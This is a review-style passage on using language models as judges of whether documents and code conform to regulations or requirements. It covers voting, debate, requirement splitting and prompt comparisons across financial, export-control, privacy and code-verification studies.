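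Correlated errors lower the ceiling on accuracy and can leave majority voting well below it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an arbiter would often have had to pick one correct analysis over many that shared the same wrong answer. Part of such a gap can be closed. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 answers from one small model into 16 groups and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed with one another. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, against a ceiling of 44.7%, without any model acting as arbiter.

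Evidence is mixed on whether models can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, cite work in which an eloquent but wrong agent sometimes swayed the others. In their own experiments with logic puzzles, pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently. Zhao and colleagues, however, gave two small models correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with every stated answer removed. The correct reasoning moved both models further towards the right answer than the incorrect reasoning did, so the content had an effect beyond length and repetition.

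### Whether deliberation beats the vote

Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model of debate, exchanging answers does not raise a judge's chance of being correct on average. The model represents each judge's belief as a count for each verdict. For example, a judge with a count of 4 for "violates", the right verdict, and 1 for "conforms" answers "violates" with probability 4/5. After each round, the judge adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it has seen, including its own, and then answers again.

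Suppose three such judges read one another's answers. On average 2.4 of the three answers are right, so each judge's expected belief in the right verdict becomes

(4 + 2.4) / (5 + 3) = 0.8

which is where it started. A particular debate can raise the belief to 0.875, if all three answers were right, or lower it to 0.5, if all were wrong, but these movements cancel on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The vote after the debate is in fact slightly worse in this example, at 88.4% instead of 89.6%, because judges that have all read the same answers are more likely to err together.

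The theorem requires that a judge's belief equal the average belief of the judges it receives answers from. This holds for identical judges that all read one another's answers, but not for every mixture of models or every pattern of communication. The model also makes a more consequential assumption, that every answer has the same weight regardless of whether it is correct or well reasoned. It therefore leaves out the greater influence of better answers, which is supposed to make deliberation useful.

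Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on seven sets of questions with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five of Llama 3.1 8B. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed mostly flat over five rounds. With Qwen it was 80.2% on medical questions in both the first and last rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%, contrary to the prediction. Accuracy in the first round also sometimes differed from that of an agent working alone. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but agents in the first debate round were right only 54% of the time. These results are evidence against the probability model as a full description of debate, but they are not evidence that debate helps. Averaged over the seven sets, a plain vote scored 76.9% with Qwen, and the best form of debate scored 73.8%.

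*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) reports that debate's gains and losses offset each other on 300 questions that require combining several facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate corrected a wrong vote on 47 questions and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 37. With Ministral 3 8B, the counts were 27 and 33.

The replies to Choi and colleagues mostly accept the proof but change its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 proof by a different Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the vote if, among other conditions, a correct answer is present at the start. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), judges weight answers by stated confidence, and expected correctness rises if confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds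 a private critique by each judge of what it has read, and expected correctness again rises if the critique tends towards the truth.

In the three-judge example, if the judges gave right answers twice the weight of wrong ones, one round of debate would raise each judge's accuracy from 80% to 84.1% and the vote's from 89.6% to 91.9%. Models seem to differ in whether they can do this. Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift in debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over the vote with the newer Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues tested models from the older generation, so their measurements may be a less reliable guide to current judges than their theorem.

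### Splitting a requirement into parts

When several judges vote, the others can outvote one judge's error, but splitting a requirement into parts creates more verdicts that can be wrong. If a judge is right on each of ten parts 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The errors occur mainly on conforming items. Under the usual rule that one flagged part makes the whole item a violation, a conforming item passes only if the judge is correct on all ten parts, so 40% of conforming items are wrongly flagged. An item that violates one part passes only if the judge misses that violation and raises no false alarm on the other nine parts, which happens 3% of the time. Splitting therefore increases both recall and false alarms, even if the judge is no better on the parts than on the whole.

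The argument for splitting a requirement is that narrower questions are easier to answer. If a direct prompt passes 80% of conforming items, a three-part split into purpose, action and conditions must judge each part correctly 92.8% of the time to match it. A ten-part split needs 97.8% accuracy on each part.

The more rules a policy has, the lower the false-alarm rate per rule must be. With 57 rules and a false-alarm rate of 2% per rule, 68% of conforming documents would get at least one flag (1 − 0.98⁵⁷) if false alarms are independent. Keeping that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,100 per rule. Correlation helps here, unlike in a vote among judges, because fewer conforming documents get a flag when the false alarms cluster in the same few documents.

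When an operator splits a requirement into parts and also has several judges vote, the order of these steps affects how many conforming items pass. With the ten parts from before, a panel of three independent judges clears 65% of conforming items if each judge reaches an overall verdict before the vote, but 93% if the panel votes on each part and then combines the results. Both methods use the same number of part-level answers. For the 57 rules, voting rule by rule would cut the share of conforming items flagged from 68% to 6.5%. But if the three judges' false alarms on each rule had a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured on a different task, the share would be at least 38%.

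### When violations are rare

Precision falls when violations are rare, as the X-38 error rates showed. If 20 of 1,000 items violate a requirement, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 18 violations and 49 conforming items, so 27% of its flags are correct. At the 57-rule policy's 68% false-alarm rate, the judge would raise about 670 false flags, and fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every violation.

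In this situation, a prompt that reduces false alarms improves precision more than one that finds more violations. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.8% would raise the share of flags that are real violations from 27% to 50%, while perfect recall would raise it to only 29%.

A second judge could also check every item that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, 87% of the flags it confirmed would be real, but recall would fall to 81%. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the second judge would confirm about 21 false alarms instead of two or three, and only 45% of the confirmed flags would be real.

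## Experiments that compare prompts on regulations and requirement documents

In December 2024, Masoudifard and colleagues compared a direct prompt, the component breakdown and the three-agent prompt on the X-38 requirement documents and on the specification of an online stockbroking application in Iran. The application must follow 30 articles issued by the national stock organisation. GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini each judged the items with passages from a plain search and, separately, with passages from the graph-based search.

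| Data | Retrieval | Judge | F1, direct | F1, breakdown | F1, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Plain | GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Broker | Plain | GPT-4o | 66.3 | 65.0 | 69.1 |
| Broker | Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| Broker | Graph | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| Aerospace | Plain | GPT-4o-mini | 56.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Aerospace | Plain | GPT-4o | 64.5 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
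| Aerospace | Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 65.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Aerospace | Graph | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 82.0 | 87.9 |

The three-agent prompt has the highest F1 in all eight rows. The breakdown beats the direct prompt in every row except the one for GPT-4o on the broker data with plain retrieval.

### What the judges had to find

Each item pairs one requirement with one passage that the requirement should follow. The broker set has 223 pairs, of which 121 conform, 68 violate and 34 are irrelevant. Its requirements are structured entries with separate fields for input, processing, output and error handling, and two engineers from the project revised them by hand. The aerospace set has 420 pairs but only 105 requirements, most of them a single sentence such as "System Initialization shall initiate the watchdog timer." The conforming pairs come from the original authors' tracing document.

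The researchers created violations by removing or replacing words, which let them score the verdicts automatically but may have made some violations easier to spot than real ones. A sentence missing a critical word can look wrong even to a judge without the reference text, whereas an engineer who misunderstands a rule usually writes a complete and fluent requirement.

Masoudifard and colleagues attribute better results on the aerospace set to its short, uniform sentences. Results were better on the aerospace set than on the broker set with the three-agent prompt, but with the direct prompt GPT-4o's F1 was nine points lower on the aerospace set. The smaller share of violations in the aerospace set (13%, compared with 30% in the broker set) explains the lower F1. With graph retrieval and the direct prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8% of the non-violating pairs in the aerospace set and 11% in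 the broker set, but the wrong flags lowered precision more in the aerospace set because it had proportionally fewer real violations.

### Retrieval or prompting

On the broker data, GPT-4o's F1 is 20 points higher with graph retrieval and three agents than with plain retrieval and the direct prompt. Most of the gain comes from retrieval. Switching from plain to graph retrieval adds 13.8 points with the direct prompt and 17.2 with three agents, while switching from the direct prompt to three agents adds 2.9 points with plain retrieval and 6.3 with graph retrieval.

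On the aerospace data, the prompt mattered more than the search. For GPT-4o, changing the search added 6.3 to 12.3 points, while going from the direct prompt to three agents added 11.1 or 17.2. Better prompts helped GPT-4o more when the search was better. This makes sense, since comparing purpose, action and conditions is of little use if the search missed the passage that contains the condition. Better prompts also helped GPT-4o-mini more with the better search on the broker data, but they helped it less with the better search on the aerospace data.

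Switching to the larger model improved results about as much as using the most elaborate prompt. With graph retrieval, GPT-4o-mini with three agents had F1 scores of 78.5 on the broker data and 70.8 on aerospace, while GPT-4o with a single direct prompt scored 80.0 and 70.8. When both models used the three-agent prompt on the broker data, GPT-4o-mini found 64 of the 68 violations and GPT-4o found 60, but GPT-4o-mini raised 31 wrong flags and GPT-4o raised 11. A team that is most concerned about missing violations, and has people to check the flags, might prefer GPT-4o-mini despite its lower F1.

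### How many items lie behind the gains

Precision and recall together give the following counts for GPT-4o with graph retrieval. A wrong flag is a verdict of "violates" on a pair that conforms or is irrelevant.

| Data | Prompt | Violations found | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Direct | 56 | 17 |
| Broker | Breakdown | 59 | 15 |
| Broker | Three agents | 60 | 11 |
| Aerospace | Direct | 46 | 30 |
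| Aerospace | Breakdown | 50 | 18 |
| Aerospace | Three agents | 51 | 11 |

The judge found four more violations in one set and five more in the other with the three-agent prompt than with the direct prompt. Neither gain in recall is distinguishable from chance at the usual threshold of 0.05 under McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two prompts disagree. The p-values would be 0.125 and 0.06 even in the most favorable case, where the three-agent prompt caught every violation that the direct prompt caught.

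The drop in wrong flags on aerospace, from 30 to 11, is better supported. Its p-value is at most 0.004 however the two sets of errors overlap. But the test treats the pairs as independent, and with about four pairs per requirement, one misread requirement could produce several wrong flags. On the broker data, the p-value for the drop from 17 to 11 could be from 0.03 to 0.34, depending on the overlap. Adding three agents to the breakdown led to one more detected violation in each set, and four fewer wrong flags in one set and seven fewer in the other. These differences are too small to show that the agents add anything to the breakdown.

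Breaking a requirement into conditions written side by side was meant to raise recall by helping judges notice changed details. In the aerospace set, recall rose by 7 points with the breakdown, while precision rose by 13. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o had already flagged 46 of the 54 planted changes, and its larger problem was reporting violations that did not exist.

Masoudifard and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much the counts would change if the same prompt ran again. They also did not match the amount of computation across prompts. A fair comparison for the three-agent prompt would be a direct prompt run several times with a majority vote. They chose the similarity threshold of 0.7 on these same documents, which may inflate all the results somewhat.

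Some recall figures also don't match the stated number of violations. The broker set should have 68, but the percentages with plain retrieval fit only a total of 72 (e.g. 73.61% is 53 of 72). With graph retrieval, they fit totals of 65, 65 and 68 for GPT-4o-mini's three prompts and 67, 68 and 68 for GPT-4o's. In the aerospace set, ten of the twelve figures fit the stated 54 and two fit 56. Dropping items with unreadable replies could explain totals below 68, but not 72. Recalculating GPT-4o's direct prompt with 68 violations lowers its F1 only from 80.0 to 79.4, which doesn't change the ranking. However, the discrepancy of four items is as large as the number of extra violations that the three-agent prompt found.

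### Financial reports

Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, took a less favourable view of elaborate prompts. Working with the accounting firm PwC Germany, they tested GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model received one accounting requirement with passages from a company's financial report and decided whether the report fully complied. Three auditors, supervised by a senior colleague, had labelled the answers.

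The English set has 100 requirements from the international standard IFRS, drawn from ten reports. Of these, 17 are labelled "yes", 82 "no" and one "unclear". The German set has 120 requirements under the national accounting code HGB, drawn from three reports, and allows a fourth label, "not applicable". The researchers wrote eight prompts. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the possible labels, weighted by how common each label is.

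| Prompt | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, German | GPT-3.5, English | Llama 2 70B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct, one sub-requirement | 73.6 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 42.6 |
| II. Chain of thought, one sub-requirement | 77.1 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| III. Direct | 71.7 | 66.7 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| IV. Chain of thought | 75.2 | 41.0 | 74.3 | 66.6 |
| V. Three imagined experts | 71.4 | 53.9 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
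| VI. Imagined experts with an example | 66.4 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 70.0 |
| VII. Direct with a "yes" example | 70.1 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 24.8 |
| VIII. Direct with a "no" example | 67.7 | 66.7 | 35.2 | 29.9 |

No prompt is best for every model, or even for one model in both languages. GPT-4 does best with prompt II in English and prompt VI in German, and each is its worst prompt in the other language. Berger and colleagues write that advanced prompts brought no significant improvement. They also write that prompt I came first in four of the twelve combinations of model and language, but in their full table of scores it leads in only one. Prompt VI, which adapts Hulbert's single-prompt discussion among experts and adds a worked example, leads in five.

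Even so, prompt VI does not make a model a good judge. Prompts III and V differ only in the imagined experts, and in English the experts raised the scores of five models by 4 to 43 points and did not change GPT-4's. But a judge that answered "no" to everything would score between 71 and 74, depending on whether the set has the 80 "no" labels that the published recall figures imply or the 82 that the researchers list. GPT-4 averaged 71.7 over all eight prompts, and no Llama model reached 71 with any prompt.

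Berger and colleagues single out Llama 2 70B for detecting non-compliance, with an F1 of 87.5 on the "no" class under prompt VI, but a judge that always answers "no" would score 89 or 90. Across the eight prompts, the share of actual violations that the model flagged ranged from 17.5% to 96.3%, while the share of its flags that were right stayed between 75% and 85%, about the proportion of violations in the set. The prompts changed how often the model answered "no" without making it noticeably better at telling a violation from a compliant report.

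The German scores are weaker evidence still, because they appear to rest on about 13 items, not 120. If 8 of 13 items were compliant, a judge that answered "yes" to all 13 would score exactly 46.89, which is the score of two Llama models. About a dozen other values in the German results also fit a set of 13 items with 8 compliant. With so few items, GPT-4's change from 40 to 76 between prompts reflects a difference of perhaps five verdicts.

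The printed prompts also have flaws. The English text of prompt IV is identical to that of prompt III and contains no request to reason. All the English prompts end with the opening of an answer field, which invites the model to give its verdict before any reasoning. Prompts VII and VIII use the same example (a company that states that all its receivables fall due within a year) with opposite answers, so one of the answers must be wrong. GPT-3.5's English score was 70.0 with the "yes" version and 35.2 with the "no" version, although "no" was the right answer for most items. GPT-4's score was only 2.4 points lower with the "no" version. A single example can sway an older model more than most reasoning instructions do, so a team that adds one should check that an expert agrees with its answer.

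### Export control

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 decide whether a research project falls under UK export controls, which universities currently do by hand. The study collected more than 1,400 outputs from only 50 project descriptions. A university compliance officer labelled the projects and marked seven as ambiguous, so the scores cover the other 43. The recall figures imply that 15 or 16 of those 43 were controlled.

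The first prompt asked the model to say whether the project's owner should apply for export control and to explain its answer. GPT-4o was right on 73.5% of projects and Llama on 70.2%, averaged over five rewordings of the prompt. Adding the UK Strategic Export Control List to the prompt made almost no difference, with GPT-4o's accuracy going to 73.0% and Llama's to 71.6%.

Next, Alotaibi and colleagues told each model to look for mistakes in its earlier reasoning and decide again. GPT-4o corrected four of its 11 errors and Llama corrected none of its 11. The researchers made this request only for answers they already knew to be wrong. In practice nobody knows which answers are wrong, and the same request might lead a model to change correct verdicts.

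The last prompt gave the model a decision flow based on the university's procedure. The model had to check whether anything leaves the UK, whether anyone involved may have a military use in mind, whether US controls apply, whether an item is on the UK list or a partner is under sanctions, and finally whether an exemption applies, such as the one for basic scientific research. GPT-4o's F1 for controlled projects rose from 68.4 to 82.4 and Llama's from 67.1 to 81.1.

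These gains are large, but they come from a small set of projects. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 86.0%, a difference of about five projects. Rewording the first prompt without changing its meaning had already moved GPT-4o's F1 between 60.6 and 70.6, and between 64.5 and 75.3 with the control list added. The decision flow beats the best of these rewordings by 7 points rather than 14. The expert had also reviewed the models' answers on the same projects, and the researchers used that feedback to refine the prompt, so part of the gain may not carry over to new projects. The decision flow may have helped when the control list did not because it adds the order of the questions and the exemptions, which the list lacks.

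Alotaibi and colleagues also changed one project's partners. Adding a Saudi university turned both models' answers from "not controlled" to "controlled", but adding a Dutch one did not. The researchers regard this as bias because the technical content was the same. The change may be correct, since export rules can depend on the destination. However, the decision flow has no question about the country involved, so an auditor could not trace such a change to a step in it.

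### Breaking down the law in advance

Kim and colleagues built a system that turns regulations into executable checklists and published one of the few 2026 comparisons on labelled regulatory cases. GPT-5 translated each law into a formal representation once, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged the cases. The EU cases came from an existing test collection. For Korea's privacy law, they assembled 406 decisions by the national regulator and used its rulings as the answer key. A flag counted as correct only if it named the article violated.

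| Method | F1, EU AI Act | F1, GDPR | F1, Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Triplets of agent, duty and action | 69.0 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| First-order logic | 87.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| Executable checklists | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

Not every breakdown helped. The triplets, the closest to a split into purpose, action and conditions, did well on the AI Act but no better than the direct prompt on the other two laws. A triplet has no slot for deadlines or exceptions, which are common in the Korean law. The executable version splits each condition by who must act, what they must do, and when and where. Splitting the cases into small separate facts instead gave an F1 of 50.2 on the Korean law.

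The slot for time can reveal a late disclosure, as in one Korean case. An agency passed facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the list of contractors until October 2021. A model reading the case as a whole concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the contractors. But the law requires that people be able to look up this information at any time, and for more than a year they could not. A checklist question about the date of disclosure reveals this gap.

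Here too, the gain came from precision. On the Korean law, the direct prompt found 87.5% of the violations, but its F1 implies that only about 18% of its flags were right. The checklists found 80.0%, and roughly 42% of their flags were right. The lower recall is partly a design choice. When a fact is missing from the record, Kim and colleagues' system does not count a violation, on the principle that the accuser bears the burden of proof. NIST's assessment procedure for government information does the reverse. An operator who copies the checklists would have to decide which default suits the requirement.

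When GPT-5 repeatedly checked and rewrote its own code, F1 stopped rising at about ten rounds. By 14 rounds, it had fallen by 16.3 points on the Korean law and 12.7 points on the GDPR.

The large differences in the table compare a small model alone with a small model that follows checklists from GPT-5. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters reached an F1 of 86.0 on the AI Act with the checklists, so the checklists must contain most of the legal reasoning. Kim and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5 and other reasoning models directly, on two tasks from US telemarketing and tax law. On the telemarketing cases, GPT-5 scored 90.7%, compared with 92.0% for the checklists. On the tax cases, the best reasoning model, GPT-5 Mini, scored 81.3%, compared with 82.7% for the checklists. These gains of 1.3 and 1.4 points are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The checklists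 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by more than 40 points on both tasks.

Gube (2025), in *Chain-of-Regulation on Modularized Queries*, found that splitting a legal task and correcting the intermediate results was almost three times as effective as chain-of-thought prompting at preventing invented legal consequences, but did not measure conformance verdicts. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) compared plain models, a retrieval system, an agent and a formal method on 1,951 real violations in Android apps and found that no approach was best on every task.

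### Telling the judge to quote the rule

A simpler way to try to make a judge use the reference text is to have it quote the relevant clause before giving its verdict. *Verdict Without the Rule* tested this with four general-purpose open models and one safety classifier, on labelled cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. The researchers split the cases into two groups by whether changing the rule had altered Llama 3.3 70B's verdict, which gave ten comparisons across the five models. No model improved significantly in any comparison. Qwen2.5-7B got significantly worse, losing 2.8 points on the cases the prompt was meant to help, where the rule had seemed to make no difference.

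The comparison is flawed because the quoting prompt included each rule in full, while the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters. Jin and Chen avoided this problem in their tests on program code by giving every prompt the same input. Still, both the full text and the quoting should have favoured the quoting prompt, so its failure to help is informative.

The quoting prompt may have had little room to improve verdicts on these cases. The four general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of them with the standard prompt, and deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than four points. If the facts of a case reveal the answer, a prompt that directs attention to the rule cannot help much. On contract excerpts, the same Llama model was right on 78.6% of items, and changes to the rule altered its verdict about four times as often as on the cases. A quoting prompt would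 have more room to help there, but the researchers did not test one. The same limit may explain why the models in the export-control study did no better with the control list than without it.

### Models that reason without being asked

Most of these experiments used models that reason only when the prompt tells them to. Current flagship models reason by default, which changes what a direct prompt measures. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, testing 36 models on mathematics, logic and reading questions, not on regulations.

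They compared chain-of-thought prompts with two ways of getting a direct answer. In the first, they asked the model to give the final answer without any working. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the reply a few words later, which left no room for reasoning. Many models ignored the instruction not to show working. On average, 29 open models wrote long answers to 43% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the logic and language questions, and many of these contained reasoning.

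A chain-of-thought prompt raised the competition mathematics score of Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, by 2.7 points over the requested answer and 16.0 points over the forced answer, with the model's reasoning mode off. On logic and language tasks, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points. The model did much of its reasoning without being asked, so the instruction added much less than the reasoning itself did. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the open models' median gain from the instruction was 0.7 points. Of the four tasks, this is the closest to comparing a document with a rule, though its answers are facts rather than verdicts.

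Ariel and colleagues also found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did not prevent the model from reasoning in the direct condition. Masoudifard and colleagues' direct prompt asks for the verdict first. If GPT-4o followed that format, the 11 points that the breakdown added on the aerospace set are a gain over answers given without prior reasoning.

None of these experiments tests a current reasoning model on labelled regulatory cases both with and without a request to think step by step. The nearest evidence is that Kim and colleagues' checklists beat the best reasoning models by a point or so, which suggests that little of the gain from explicit reasoning would remain. A breakdown could still help such a model if it supplies something the model would not come up with on its own, such as the question about dates in the Korean case or the exemptions in the export-control flow. An operator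 can find out by giving the judge the same labelled items with and without the breakdown, and checking how often it writes out its reasoning anyway when the breakdown is absent.

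## Experiments on program code, where the right verdict can be tested

Program code has an advantage over regulations as a test of LLM judges, because anyone can run a program to check whether it meets its written requirement, without relying on an expert's opinion. If a program is required to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it must return 7 for 35 and 21. Farrag describes a faulty version from QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known bugs, that turns 35 and 21 into 14 and 21 and then repeats that step forever, so it never returns 7. The judges in these experiments only read the program and the requirement, much as they would read a design and a regulation.

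Tests are also an imperfect standard, since they cover only some inputs. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked 460 Java and Python tasks before using them. They discarded 59 because the reference solution failed its own tests, and 27 more because a program that did nothing useful passed. Requirements for short programs are also more precise than most regulations. Error rates on code are therefore a poor guide to error rates on compliance documents, but changes in error rates caused by the prompt alone may carry over.

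### Asking for an explanation or a repair

Jin and Chen used more than 700 tasks from three collections: HumanEval (164 Python tasks), MBPP (533 entries based on simple programming problems) and QuixBugs (40). Each task has one requirement, a correct program and a faulty program, which lets the study measure both kinds of error on the same tasks. Five models judged the programs under three prompts, which differ only in what the model must write:

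- The direct prompt asks only for yes or no.
- The explain prompt asks for yes or no and then a short explanation.
- The repair prompt asks for yes or no and then, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The table gives the HumanEval results in percent.

| Judge | False alarms: direct | Explain | Repair | Missed violations: direct | Explain | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
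| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

With the repair prompt, GPT-4o caught the four faulty programs that it had passed under the direct prompt, but it also rejected an additional 77 correct programs. If only 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, the share of its rejections that were right would fall from 29% with the direct prompt to 13% with the repair prompt.

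The request for an explanation affected the other models differently. Claude became somewhat stricter and Gemini hardly changed, while Mistral became more lenient, raising fewer false alarms but missing more than twice as many violations. The request for a repair, by contrast, raised the false alarm rate for all five models on all three collections, by 4 to 52 percentage points compared with the direct prompt.

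The size of the effect for any one model is less certain. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval under the repair prompt is 36.0% in one of the paper's tables and 46.0% in another. GPT-4o's rate under the direct prompt is 26.2% in this paper, but *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Jin and Chen, 2025), reported 47.6%. A ten-point gap between two prompts could therefore come from something other than the prompt.

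The MBPP results are the least trustworthy. Farrag found that the 533 entries come from only 91 distinct requirements, and that 277 of the 528 distinct faulty programs do not compile. Most of these have indentation errors, which the prompt tells the judge to ignore. In 28 cases, the program is correct apart from its indentation, so a judge that followed the instruction and answered "yes" would be scored as missing a violation.

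### The same prompts on 2026 models

Farrag reran the experiment on six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original labels and scoring, their average false alarm rate rose from 14.9% under the direct prompt to 20.3% under the repair prompt. For Jin and Chen's five models, it rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. The rate grew by a factor of about 1.4 in both studies, but it was much lower for the newer models under both prompts.

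On the programs that passed Farrag's label audit, which also include Java translations, the false alarm rate was 10.6% with the direct prompt, 14.0% with the explain prompt and 16.0% with the repair prompt. After Farrag corrected more labels, the rate rose only from 3.7% with the direct prompt to 5.9% with the repair prompt. Missed violations stayed at or near 1% on the audited programs under either prompt, so a stricter prompt could catch almost no more. The model mattered more than the prompt. With the direct prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash raised false alarms on 1.9% of the audited correct programs and GPT-6 Luna on 24.8%.

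The repair prompt causes extra false alarms, but when the judges correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their repairs passed the tests. For 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, Farrag estimates that the prompt adds about two false alarms and supplies about nine working repairs. However, a developer who trusts a false alarm can introduce a fault. Of the repairs the judges proposed for programs labelled correct, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run.

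### The verdict comes before the explanation

In all of Jin and Chen's prompts, the model answers yes or no before it explains anything, so the explanation cannot shape the verdict. The request for an explanation or a fix does affect the verdict, because the model has already read it when it answers. In the repair prompt, both later steps begin "If your answer was NO", so only a rejection leads to further work. This may suggest to the model that there is a defect to find, and Jin and Chen also suspect that asking for a fix biases models towards finding fault.

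The experiment shows that a judge becomes stricter when the prompt announces a repair. It doesn't test whether step-by-step prompting improves accuracy, although the two researchers present their result as a challenge to that idea, and it leaves open what would happen if the judge reasoned first. A clean test would keep the instructions the same and change only the order of the verdict and the explanation, as a prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does by putting the verdict first.

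Farrag's models ran with default or high reasoning settings, so most of them probably reasoned in hidden text before answering. False alarms still rose with the repair prompt, which suggests that asking for a repair can influence the reasoning as well as answers given without it.

Jin and Chen's 2025 study includes two prompts that do put the reasoning before the verdict. One has the model list the obligations in the requirement, mark each as satisfied or not, and then decide. The other has it describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two descriptions point by point. Both resemble the component breakdown. The table shows false alarms as percentages for the three collections.

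| Judge | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 47.6 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | List of obligations | 28.0 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison of behaviour | 14.6 | 31.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct | 40.9 | 33.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | List of obligations | 32.3 | 30.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Comparison of behaviour | 26.2 | 37.5 | 15.0 |
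| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 22.0 | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | List of obligations | 17.1 | 33.9 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Comparison of behaviour | 22.0 | 37.3 | 17.5 |

Reasoning before the verdict lowered false alarms in 14 of the 18 comparisons with the direct prompt. But this study used only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have had no false alarms, and it is unclear whether the prompts made the judges more accurate or only more lenient. Both prompts also omit the request for a repair, but that cannot explain the improvement over the direct prompt, which doesn't include that request either.

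Crupi and colleagues did include faulty programs, and they found little benefit from reasoning first. Their best judge, GPT-4-turbo, agreed poorly with the test results under all four prompts. On Java, its kappa was 0.17 when it gave a rating with a rationale, 0.16 when it gave only the rating, and 0.21 when it reasoned first. On Python, the figures were 0.07, 0.05 and 0.10. A more elaborate reasoning prompt scored 0.15 on Java and 0.11 on Python.

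The errors also ran in a different direction from those in Jin and Chen's study. Even when it reasoned first, GPT-4-turbo passed half of the faulty Java programs. Language models wrote most of the programs in this study, and the faults in those programs were the models' own mistakes. When Crupi and colleagues planted small errors in programs that GPT-4-turbo had rightly accepted, it flagged at least 88% of the altered programs. It may have done so partly because it tends to reject any altered program, since it also rejected 21% of the Java and 36% of the Python programs after rewrites that left their behaviour unchanged. Still, the contrast suggests that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, which was already a concern with the X-38 documents.

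### When reasoning first helps and when it hurts

Models trained to reason at length judge code better than models without that training. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models which of two answers to a programming task was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, chose correctly 82% of the time, while the models without reasoning training stayed below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage is smaller when the judge sees one program at a time, as in conformance judging. When ten reasoning models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, most gave the correct and the faulty program the same score in about half the cases.

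Research on general judging supports the same conclusion. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), worked examples and scoring guides improve models that do not reason, but not enough to match those that do. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when the prompt made them give a verdict without explaining it first.

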